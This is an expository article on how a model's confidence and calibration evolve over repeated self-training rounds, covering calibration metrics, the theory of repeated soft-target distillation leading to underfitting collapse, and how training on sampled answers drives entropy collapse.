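# How confidence and calibration change over repeated rounds of self-training

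## What a round of self-training is and how confidence is tracked across rounds

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on targets that the model itself produced. For example, an image classifier can label photographs and then learn from those labels, or a language model can write answers to questions and then learn from the answers. The newly trained model can then produce targets for another round, and researchers often run several rounds. They usually self-train language models because good human-written data is scarce. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) uses model-written solutions to mathematics and programming problems for this reason. Self-training also happens by accident, because new models train on recent web text that contains model-written material.

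A model assigns probabilities to its outputs, and people act on those probabilities. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) point out in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that a self-trained model may stay as accurate as before while becoming more confident in its mistakes, a deterioration that accuracy benchmarks won't detect. Whether confidence rises or falls depends on the design of the loop. Repeatedly fitting whole predicted distributions tends to flatten them, at the limit until predictions no longer depend on the input (underfitting collapse). Repeatedly fitting single sampled answers tends to sharpen the distributions, at the limit until nearly all probability lies on one output, right or wrong (entropy collapse).

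### The loop

Self-training starts with a model $M_0$, trained in the ordinary way, and a pool of inputs. $M_0$ produces a target for each input, and a filter may remove some of these targets. Training on the rest yields $M_1$, which produces the next set of targets from the same pool, and so on. Each pass is called a round, or generation.

Sumit and colleagues use a very simple loop. They start with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and a pool of 3,000 trivia questions. In each round, the current model writes one short answer to every question. The researchers then fine-tune the model (that is, continue training its existing weights) for two passes over the 3,000 question–answer pairs, and the fine-tuned model answers the same questions in the next round. Five rounds produce six models, counting the starting model $M_0$. The researchers test all six on the same 600 multiple-choice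 questions, which do not overlap with the pool.

Much of the evidence on repeated self-training comes from three older kinds of training loop. One is self-distillation, which fits a new model to the predictions of an old model with the same architecture. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) train a network on labelled data, then train a second network with the same architecture, starting from a new random seed, to both predict the correct labels and match the first network's output distribution. The second network can then serve as the teacher for a third.

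Expert iteration comes from game playing. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) pairs a fast neural network, the apprentice, with a slow tree search, the expert, to play the board game Hex. The search uses the network's suggestions to look ahead. A new network learns to imitate the search and then guides a stronger search. In language-model work, the name usually refers to a simpler loop that samples many answers, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them.

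*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies self-training to written reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and only reasoning that ends in the correct answer is added to the training set. When the model fails, STaR gives it the correct answer as a hint, collects new reasoning, and trains on it as though there had been no hint.

### Four choices

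Consider a classifier that gives a photograph 70% for "cat", 25% for "lynx" and 5% for "dog". A soft target is that whole list. If $q_k$ is the old model's probability for class $k$ and $p_k$ the new model's, training minimises

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k .$$

A sampled target is one draw from the list, which is "cat" seven times in ten, and training then minimises $-\log p_y$ for the drawn class $y$ as if $y$ were correct. Averaged over endless draws, this loss equals the loss on the full list, but a single draw of "cat" for a photograph leaves out the 25% for "lynx". Some loops always use the most probable output instead of sampling. Anthony and colleagues tried both hard and soft targets in Hex, where the search runs 10,000 simulated games per position. The hard target is the move that the search explored most, and the soft target is the share of simulations that went to each move. Loops over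 text can rarely use soft targets for whole answers, because there are far too many possible answers to list, so they mostly train on sampled text.

Next comes the matter of a check. In an unchecked loop every output becomes a training target, mistakes included. A checked loop has a verifier, meaning whatever decides that an answer is correct: a known solution, a set of software tests, perhaps another model. With a pass-or-fail verifier $r(x,y)$, equal to 1 or 0, the distribution that the new model learns is, as Singh and colleagues write it,

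$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\, p(y \mid x).$$

Filtering removes the wrong answers and keeps the remaining ones in their original proportions to each other. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, the next round's examples for that problem are all successes. A problem the model never solves contributes no examples, so STaR uses hints to fill this gap. STaR also checks only the final answer, so it keeps faulty reasoning that reaches the right one.

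A loop may also keep training on the original labels, as born-again networks do. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) analyses repeated self-distillation in which each step fits a weighted combination of the true targets $y$ and the model's outputs $q$. The target is in effect $\alpha y + (1-\alpha) q$, and setting $\alpha = 0$ gives self-training on the model's outputs alone. Language models can similarly be trained on a mix of human-written solutions and their own. An earlier method called ReST did this, but Singh and colleagues, whose method descends from it, left the human solutions out. Training on labels can introduce answers to which the model had given hardly any probability, whereas using labels to check answers can only remove ones the model wrote.

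The last choice is which weights each round starts from. Furlanello and colleagues start from random weights. Zelikman and colleagues restart each round from the original pretrained model to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues do the same to limit drift from that model. Sumit and colleagues instead train $M_g$ further to get $M_{g+1}$, as do Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) in *EPICAR*, whose loop also trains the model to judge its own answers. With continued training, changes accumulate in both the weights and the data. Restarting prevents only the accumulation in the weights, because the targets for $M_{g+1}$ still come from $M_g$.

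### Confidence, calibration and entropy

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct, and it can be measured in several ways. For a classifier, or a language model answering a multiple-choice question, it is normally the probability of the top option. Yeom and colleagues instead ask the model afterward whether its answer is correct, then divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". One can also sample answers to the same question repeatedly and use the share that agree, though with five samples that share can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. These measures may not change together from round to round. For language models in general, Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, also distinguish calibration in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from calibration in answering questions.

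Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when, for every level $p$,

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p ,$$

so that of answers given with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in the bin:

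$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

ECE compares confidence with accuracy within each bin, so it can detect errors that cancel out in the overall averages. If a model gives fifty answers at 90% confidence and fifty at 30%, and 60% of each group are right, its mean confidence equals its accuracy, but its ECE is 0.30. ECE also depends somewhat on the number of bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 and others use ten, so small differences between papers mean little.

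The Brier score avoids bins. With $f_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$ and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared error

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2 ,$$

and lower is better. It mixes several things. A standard decomposition splits it into a calibration term, a term for how far accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and a term that depends on overall accuracy alone, so a Brier score can improve while calibration stands still. A multi-class version, which *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses, sums the squared errors over all options and runs from 0 to 2. With two options it is exactly double the other one.

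Entropy measures how spread out a predicted distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

Entropy is zero when all probability lies on one outcome and largest, at $\log K$, when all $K$ outcomes are equally likely. For text, researchers often average it over the tokens of the answers a model generates. Because the formula uses no labels, entropy is easy to track during training, but it can fall whether the model is improving or getting worse.

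### What a change of temperature alters

A model computes a score $z_k$ for each option before it turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number $T$ on the way:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A $T$ above 1 softens every prediction, moving it towards $1/K$ for each option as $T$ grows, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens predictions towards certainty. Guo and colleagues correct a trained model's calibration by choosing the $T$ that best fits a held-out set of labelled examples. Changing $T$ keeps the scores in the same order, so the top option and the accuracy stay the same. Confidence and entropy change, and ECE and the Brier score generally do too.

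Mattei and Loureiro prove that a classifier's entropy never falls as the temperature $T$ rises. They also show that the entropy of whole texts can fall, because in practice the temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose there are two likely first tokens, and the slightly likelier one has many possible continuations while the other has practically one. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier token appear in more samples, which can raise the entropy of the text as a whole.

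Discrimination is separate from calibration and describes how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

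Yeom and colleagues describe AUROC as unaffected by temperature $T$. This is exactly true for two options, including their yes-or-no reading of confidence. With more options it is only roughly true, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, because the effect of $T$ on the top probability depends on how the rest is distributed. For example, one question might have option probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another 48%, 26% and 26%. At $T = 1$, the top answer to the first question ranks higher. At $T = 0.5$, the top probabilities become about 51% and 63%, so the order flips. This re-ranking can change AUROC slightly in either direction, but it adds no new information about which answers are right.

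For language models there is one more quantity to watch. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n \ge k$ samples per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} .$$

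Unlike pass@1, pass@k depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems. Suppose one model solves every problem in half of its attempts, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at $k = 10$ the first reaches 99.9% while the second stays at 50%. Sampling temperature therefore affects pass@k considerably, and Chen and colleagues tune it separately for each $k$, using higher temperatures for larger $k$.

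### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each, gets 60 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. A round of self-training might then raise both accuracy and confidence to 80%, or it might raise only confidence to 80% while accuracy stays at 60%.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 60% | 60% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.24 |
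| Accuracy and confidence both rise | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Only confidence rises | 60% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Entropy falls by the same amount whether the model learns or only sharpens, so entropy alone cannot distinguish the two. Calibration worsens only when accuracy rises less than confidence. In the bottom row, the round has the same effect as applying a temperature of 0.29 to the original model, and a temperature of 3.4 would undo it. In an intermediate case, where accuracy rose to 70% and confidence to 80%, the model would be better at the task but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.10.

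How a round appears to affect calibration also depends on how well calibrated the model was before it. Suppose two models both get 60 of 100 questions right, one with 90% confidence on every question and the other with 60%, and a round softens each model's confidence as a temperature of 2 would. The overconfident model's confidence falls to 75%, and its ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.15. The calibrated model's confidence falls to 55%, and its ECE rises from zero to 0.05. Neither model has learned anything, yet the same change improves one ECE and worsens the other. Many neural networks start out overconfident, so any softening looks like an improvement in raw ECE, at least until confidence drops well below accuracy. Sumit and colleagues address this by calibrating first. They fit a temperature to $M_0$ on half of the test questions, apply that same temperature to the later model, and record its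 mean confidence minus its accuracy on the other half. A positive difference means that confidence has risen relative to accuracy since the calibrated start, and a negative difference means that it has fallen.

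## Theory of fitting soft predictions again and again: useful smoothing, then underfitting

A model that fits its own predictions gets no new information about the task, yet born-again networks often outperform their teachers. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) gives the first theoretical analysis of why this can happen. It studies kernel regression, a method that fits smooth functions to data and has an exact formula for the solution. In this setting, each round of self-distillation makes the fitted function simpler, which mostly removes noise in early rounds but also removes signal in later ones.

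### The fit and its recurrence

Take $K$ training points $x_k$ with numerical labels $y_k$. Many functions pass close to all of them, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. It picks the function with the smallest penalty $R(f)$ among those whose mean squared error stays within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\min_f R(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \bigl(f(x_k)-y_k\bigr)^2 \le \epsilon .$$

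The penalty $R(f)$ might measure how sharply the function bends, and it is zero only for the function that is zero everywhere. Equivalently, one can minimise the mean squared error plus $c\,R(f)$, with the positive number $c$ chosen so that the error is exactly $\epsilon$. A larger $c$ means stronger regularization, which favours simpler functions.

The penalty and the positions of the inputs together determine a $K \times K$ matrix with positive eigenvalues $d_1, \dots, d_K$. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training points, or a direction of the data. Under a penalty on bending, slow waves have large $d$ and rapid wiggles have small $d$. Any set of labels is a sum of such patterns. If the labels contain an amount $z_k$ of pattern $k$, the fitted values contain

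$$\frac{d_k}{c+d_k}\, z_k .$$

Self-distillation uses these fitted values as the next round's labels. The inputs and the penalty stay the same, so the patterns do too, and each round multiplies each pattern's contribution by another factor $d_k/(c+d_k)$. This factor is always below 1, but it is close to 1 for strong patterns, where $d_k$ is much larger than $c$, and close to 0 for weak ones. Strong patterns therefore last many rounds. Repeated multiplication widens the gap between strong and weak patterns, so the weak ones vanish first and fewer and fewer patterns contribute to the fitted function.

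In the end the labels become so small that the zero function satisfies the tolerance. This happens once $\|y_t\|^2 \le K\epsilon$, where $y_t$ is the vector of labels in round $t$. The zero function also has the smallest possible penalty, so the method selects it, and every later round returns zero again. This is underfitting collapse in its plainest form, and a loop of this kind can't escape it. Mobahi and colleagues prove, however, that the loop can run for at least

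$$\underline{t} = \frac{\|y_0\|/\sqrt{K\epsilon}\;-\;1}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d_{\max}}{d_{\min}},$$

rounds before collapse. The numerator compares the size of the original labels with the error that the method tolerates, and $\kappa$ measures how unequal the directions are. A tighter tolerance buys more rounds. At a tolerance of exactly zero the model would reproduce its labels perfectly, and every round would return the same function.

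### An example with two directions

Suppose the function has only two directions, a strong one with $d = 1$ and a weak one with $d = 0.1$, and hold $c$ at 0.1. Each fit then multiplies the strong component by $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$ and the weak component by $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. Suppose the true function has a strong component of 1 and a weak component of 0, but noise has added 0.5 to the weak component of the labels. The last column below gives the squared distance between the fitted function's two components and the true ones.

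| Fits | Strong direction's factor | Weak direction's factor | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.004 | 0.28 |

The raw labels have a squared error of 0.25. Two fits cut it to 0.05, but after eight fits it is higher than it was for the raw labels. Every round works the same way, shrinking both the noise and the signal. The error eventually rises because the signal keeps shrinking after the noise is gone.

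In the paper $c$ changes with each round, which makes the decline faster. The tolerance $\epsilon$ stays fixed while the labels shrink, so the allowed error becomes a larger share of the labels and the method applies a heavier penalty. In the example, a tolerance that gives $c = 0.1$ at the first fit gives $c$ of about 0.27, 0.57 and 1.40 at the next three. The strong direction falls to 0.91, 0.72, 0.46 and 0.19 of its original size, and the fifth fit returns zero. With $c$ held at 0.1, the strong direction would still have 0.68 of its original size after four fits and would never reach zero. The guarantee is very cautious here. The labels are 4.2 times as large as $\sqrt{K\epsilon}$ and $\kappa$ is 10, so the formula guarantees only $3.2/10$, or about a third of a round.

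Mobahi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a noisy sine curve. They sample $\sin(2\pi x)$ at 11 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is the integral of the squared second derivative, and the tolerance is 0.04. Self-distillation at first brings the fitted curve closer to the sine, then flattens it too much. After four fits (the original and three rounds of self-distillation), the solution collapses to zero. The factors for the 11 directions shrink as the theorem predicts, the small ones fastest. One small dataset can only illustrate the mechanism, but they also saw test accuracy rise and then fall in image classifiers.

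### Why early stopping is different

A looser fit to the training data might seem to achieve the same thing without any repetition. Mobahi and colleagues consider early stopping in this sense, as one fit to the true labels with a larger tolerance. That raises $c$, but it applies the factor only once. For a strong direction $k$ and a weak direction $j$, the ratio of their factors after one fit is

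$$\frac{d_k}{d_j}\cdot\frac{c+d_j}{c+d_k},$$

which stays below $d_k/d_j$ however large $c$ becomes. Repeated fits multiply such ratios together, so their product has no ceiling.

In the two-direction example, four fits at $c = 0.1$ reduce the weak direction to 0.06 and leave the strong one at 0.68. A single fit needs $c = 1.5$ to reduce the weak direction as far, and it leaves only 0.40 of the strong one. Self-distillation therefore smooths more selectively than a single fit. It also reaches a lower squared error in this example, 0.046 after two fits compared with about 0.055 for the best single fit.

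This argument covers early stopping only when that means loosening the tolerance. The analysis assumes each fit is solved exactly, so it does not cover the more common practice of stopping an optimiser after fewer steps.

### Where the shrinkage comes from

Soft targets do not cause shrinkage by themselves. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) study generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, fitted by maximum likelihood with no penalty. They prove that a student that uses only some of the teacher's input features reaches the same final solution whether it trains on the teacher's predictions or on the true labels. This holds for both an endless stream of data and a fixed dataset. In linear regression, fitting projects the labels onto the space of predictions the model can make. The student's space lies inside the teacher's,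 so projecting onto the teacher's space and then onto the student's gives the same result as projecting onto the student's directly. Training on the teacher's predictions is still faster, because they remove the labels' random variation from each gradient step.

A student with exactly the teacher's features would recover the teacher, because projecting onto the same space a second time changes nothing. In the kernel setting, the shrinkage therefore comes from the penalty, which each round applies again to targets that earlier rounds have already shrunk.

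A shortage of data can act like a penalty. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analyse linear regression with more features than training examples. Only the first fit uses real, noisy labels. In each later round, the current model labels a fresh set of inputs, and the next model uses the coefficients with the smallest norm that reproduce those labels. The new inputs span only part of the feature space, so the new model loses whatever the old one had learned outside that part.

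Let $\tau$ be the number of features per example, minus 1. A direction in which the inputs have variance $s$ keeps, in the limit of large datasets, a share

$$\frac{s}{s+\tau}$$

of its signal at each fit. This has the same form as $d/(d+c)$, although there is no penalty. Meanwhile, the error that comes from the original label noise falls by a factor of $1+\tau$ per round. With two features per example, $\tau = 1$ and this error halves every round, while a direction with $s = 20$ keeps 95% of its signal at each fit and still has 61% after ten fits. Test error therefore falls while there is noise to remove and rises once the lost signal outweighs it.

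The U-shape appears only under certain conditions. If there are at least as many examples as features, further rounds change nothing. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, signal and noise shrink at matching rates, and Wu and colleagues find that the error either only rises or only falls. Early rounds help when the signal lies mainly in strong directions and much of the noise lies in weak ones, though any signal in the weak directions disappears along with the noise.

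### Keeping the true labels in the mix

Every loop so far trains on the model's predictions alone after the first fit. Borup and Andersen show how much changes with their mixed targets, $\alpha y + (1-\alpha)q$, in which the true labels $y$ keep a weight $\alpha$. They hold the penalty $c$ fixed. If $b_t$ is the share of a direction that remains after $t$ fits, then

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{d}{c+d}\,\bigl(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,b_t\bigr).$$

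For $\alpha = 0$ this is the old recurrence, and $b_t$ decays to zero. For any positive $\alpha$ the labels return at full size in every round, and $b_t$ settles at a positive value. Setting $b_{t+1} = b_t$ and solving gives

$$b_\infty = \frac{d}{d + c/\alpha}.$$

This is the factor for one ordinary fit to the true labels with penalty $c/\alpha$ in place of $c$, so infinitely many rounds have the same effect as one fit with stronger regularization. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the penalty is four times as strong. In the two-direction example, the factors would settle at 0.71 and 0.20, compared with 0.91 and 0.50 after the first fit.

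Borup and Andersen repeat the sine-curve experiment with a different kernel and a fixed penalty. When no labels are mixed into the targets, the fitted curve improves at first, then flattens and drifts towards zero. With $\alpha = 0.25$, successive curves differ much less and have nearly converged after six fits. When they use held-out data to choose the best $\alpha$ at each step, rounds of distillation after the first barely change the curve.

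Labels therefore prevent collapse but don't guarantee improvement. If the original penalty was already strong enough, $c/\alpha$ is too strong, and the loop converges to an underfitted solution. Running the loop to its limit also loses the selectivity of repeated fitting, because a single fit with penalty $c/\alpha$ would produce the same function.

### Weights outside the usual range

So far the weight on the labels has stayed between 0 and 1. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, allow any real weights that sum to 1, including negative ones, and choose different weights for each round. They study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. The best factor for a direction is its squared signal divided by the sum of its squared signal and its noise. Ordinary ridge regression has only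 one adjustable number, $c$, for all directions, and in general no single $c$ gives every direction its best factor.

Extra rounds give more freedom to choose each direction's factor. In one fit, a direction's factor is $a = d/(c+d)$. After $k$ rounds of self-distillation, the overall factor is $a$ times a polynomial of degree $k$ in $a$, whose coefficients depend on the chosen weights. If the data have $r$ directions, all of different strengths, $r$ rounds are enough to give every direction its own best factor. Pareek and colleagues prove that further rounds cannot improve on this.

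In the two-direction example, two rounds are enough to bring the squared error to zero. The first round puts weight 2.31 on the labels and −1.31 on the predictions, and the second puts −4.79 on the labels and 5.79 on the predictions. Together, these weights make the strong direction's factor 1 and the weak direction's factor 0. Choosing them requires knowing that the weak direction contains only noise.

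The gain is largest when all of the signal lies in one direction. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise. Pareek and colleagues construct problems in which $r$ rounds reduce the excess risk, meaning the error beyond unavoidable noise, to at most $\sigma^2/K$. Ridge regression with the best possible penalty has an excess risk of at least $0.98\,r\sigma^2/K$, which is larger by a factor of about $r$, and $r$ can be as large as the input dimension. They also prove that the advantage over a single round of distillation can grow in proportion to $r$, though with a much smaller constant. The excess risk after a single round is at least $(0.99/512)\,r\sigma^2/K$, so this bound implies an advantage only when $r$, the number of directions, exceeds about 517.

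These gains disappear if all directions have the same strength, because their factors can then never differ, or if the signal is equally large in every direction. In both cases, well-tuned ridge regression is already as good as any number of rounds. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) studies random inputs in high dimensions. It shows that if the inputs have extra variance in $s$ distinct directions, $s$ rounds can match the best method that rescales directions, and in general fewer rounds cannot. The optimal procedure uses a different penalty in each fit, and all but one of these penalties are negative. It also has no advantage over tuned ridge regression when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

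Results on real data are mixed. On an air-quality dataset, Pareek and colleagues report a test error of 2.01 for the best ridge regression, 1.99 after one round of self-distillation and 1.06 after two. The weights on the previous model's predictions were −0.9 and −16.2, so the second round gave the true labels a weight of 17.2 and moved its training targets far away from the earlier predictions. On a dataset of household appliance energy use, self-distillation brought no improvement.

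### When another round cannot hurt

*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) proves that risk, here the expected squared error on new data, never rises with the number of rounds if each round uses the best mixing weight. Each round fits a mix of the model's predictions, with weight $\xi$, and the current labels, with weight $1-\xi$. Setting $\xi = 0$ reproduces the current model, so the best $\xi$ can't give a higher risk than that model has.

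Their formulas also give the size of the improvement. If $R_k(c)$ is the risk after $k$ rounds and $R_k'(c)$ its slope as the penalty increases, then

$$\xi^\star = -\frac{c}{2}\,\frac{R_k'(c)}{D_k}, \qquad R_{k+1} = R_k - \frac{c^2}{4}\,\frac{R_k'(c)^2}{D_k},$$

where $D_k$ is the mean squared difference between the current model's predictions and those of a model refitted to them. When a stronger penalty would reduce the risk, the slope is negative and the best weight on the predictions is positive. When the model is already too heavily regularized, the best weight is negative, and the next model should move away from its predecessor's predictions.

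The formula for $\xi^\star$ also gives the point where ordinary self-distillation starts to do harm. The risk is quadratic in $\xi$ with its minimum at $\xi^\star$, and training on predictions alone means $\xi = 1$, so such a round lowers the risk only if $\xi^\star$ is greater than one half. This condition holds in a badly underregularized model, but each round of this kind adds regularization, so the condition fails in a long enough loop.

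The guarantee depends on how predictions and labels are mixed. Dang and colleagues mix the latest predictions with the latest labels, which are mixtures from earlier rounds. If each round instead uses the original labels, the available choices may not include the current model. In their simulations, two such rounds can have a higher risk than one. Pareek and colleagues also use the original labels, but they choose the weights for all rounds together. A longer chain can then always reproduce a shorter one, so its best result is at least as good.

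These results are consistent with Mobahi and colleagues' collapse theorem because the loops receive different information. The collapsing loop uses the true labels only in the first fit and keeps the weight on predictions at 1 whether or not another round helps. The favourable theorems assume that later fits use the labels again and that someone chooses the weights by their effect on prediction error. Pareek and colleagues estimate that effect on a labelled validation set. Dang and colleagues, like Lecoiu and colleagues, estimate it from the original training labels by generalized cross-validation, which corrects the training error for the model's flexibility. Without labels, neither method can be used to decide when to reverse or stop.

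Even optimal weights guarantee only that each round is no worse than the previous one. Distillation can greatly improve a model with a poorly chosen penalty, but one could also choose a better penalty. Dang and colleagues compare the best distilled model with the best ridge regression on four real datasets. Distillation has the lower minimum risk on two and offers no gain on the other two.

### What shrinking scores imply for confidence

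These theorems are about squared error, not calibration. Mobahi and colleagues extend their analysis to classification by fitting a separate function for each class, with labels of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The outputs shrink towards zero. If a classifier's scores shrank in the same way before the usual conversion to probabilities, the probabilities would approach equality across the classes. The theorems therefore suggest, but do not prove, that repeatedly fitting soft predictions pushes a model towards underconfidence.

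Suppose a model chooses between two options with 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time. If its scores shrink like the strong direction in the earlier example and its accuracy stays the same, its confidence falls to 88% after one fit, 86% after two, 82% after four and 74% after eight. The model starts out overconfident by 10 percentage points, is overconfident by only 2 after four fits, and is underconfident by 6 after eight. As with any softening, the point where calibration starts to worsen depends on the initial overconfidence, so it may not be the point where prediction error starts to rise.

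Repeated fitting rescales some scores more than others, whereas a change of temperature rescales them all equally. If another answer also starts at 90% confidence but its score depends entirely on the weak direction, its confidence falls to 53% after four fits, while the first answer's is still 82%. The ranking of answers by confidence can therefore change, which can change AUROC. AUROC should improve if weak directions mainly carry noise, and worsen if they carry the evidence that identifies unusual but genuine cases. The most probable class can also change, so accuracy may change too.

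It is uncertain how strongly this applies to neural networks. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, and for a soft target $q$ that loss is lowest when the new model's distribution equals $q$. A network that could fit its targets perfectly would therefore not become less confident. Any softening must come from something that prevents an exact copy, such as a penalty on the weights, limited training or too little data. How fast the predictions soften will depend on these details, and where they end up may too. For example, if the penalty does not restrict the average output, predictions should shrink towards the overall class frequencies instead of equal probabilities.

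Expected calibration error (ECE) could also miss the final collapse. With ten equally common classes, a fully collapsed model gives each class 10% and is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. The largest underconfidence would appear earlier, when the scores are already small but the correct class still has the highest one.

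## Theory of training on sampled answers: why confidence can rise without new knowledge

Repeatedly training a model on sampled answers tends to raise its confidence, although this adds no more information about the task than training on soft predictions does. Some of the rise comes from chance in the sampling, and the rest comes from common sampling and training settings that favour answers to which the model already gives higher probability.

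### The neutral case

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y)$. It draws one answer from exactly this distribution and takes one training step that makes the drawn answer more likely. The step follows the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y)$, the direction in parameter space that raises this quantity fastest. Averaged over all the answers the model might have drawn, the gradient is

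$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

The probabilities of the possible answers sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the updates from sampled answers cancel on average. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and its only parameter is a score $z$, the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$ in favour of A. Drawing A raises the score by 0.3, and drawing B lowers it by 0.7. A is drawn more often, but B changes the score more, so the average change is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$.

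A model samples its likely answers more often, but each unlikely answer it samples pushes it harder, so the average gradient is zero. People often explain rising confidence using only the first effect. Sumit and colleagues conclude from the zero gradient that self-training does not have to sharpen a model, and that any systematic sharpening must come from some departure from this ideal case. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to argue that a model learns nothing from its own unmodified samples. Both conclusions concern the average step. Individual steps are almost never zero, and their effects on entropy need not cancel even when the steps do.

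### Two answers, ten samples

Suppose a model assigns answer A a probability of 70% on each of many questions, and A is correct on 70% of them, so the model is calibrated. In each round, the model samples ten answers to each question, and refitting then sets its probability of A on that question to the share of the ten answers that were A.

If the current probability is $p$, the expected share is also $p$. A sequence like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is a martingale. The share still varies from draw to draw, with variance $p(1-p)/10$. Now consider $p(1-p)$ itself, which, like entropy, is largest at an even split and zero at certainty. Writing $p'$ for the new probability,

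$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p'(1-p')\bigr] = p(1-p) - \mathrm{Var}(p') = \Bigl(1-\tfrac{1}{10}\Bigr)\,p(1-p) .$$

Expected uncertainty therefore shrinks by a tenth per round, although the probability of A stays the same on average. The Brier score rises by exactly as much as the uncertainty falls.

| Rounds | Average $p(1-p)$ | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.231 |
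| 5 | 0.124 | 0.296 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.347 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 0.394 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.420 |

Once all ten samples agree, the model gives that answer 100% of the time, so all later samples agree too. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses this loop for any number of samples $n$, where the factor is $1-1/n$. The model eventually becomes certain of one answer to every question, and the chance that this answer is B equals B's original probability, here 30%. Bounds the paper quotes from earlier work imply that between 0.4% and 2.2% of the questions are still undecided after 50 rounds.

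Nothing in the loop depends on which answer is right. Of the questions that end at A, 70% have A as the right answer, and of those that end at B, 30% have B. The final accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58 ,$$

while confidence is 100%. The model began with an accuracy of 70% and an ECE of zero, and it ends with an accuracy of 58% and an ECE of 0.42. The damage starts at once. After a single round, mean confidence is 71% and accuracy is 66%, if a coin toss settles the ties.

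An answer sampled once from the original model is also correct 58% of the time. At the start, always choosing the most probable answer gave higher accuracy, because A was more likely to be correct and the model still gave it the higher probability. By the end, the loop has in effect sampled one answer per question and trained the model to always give that answer.

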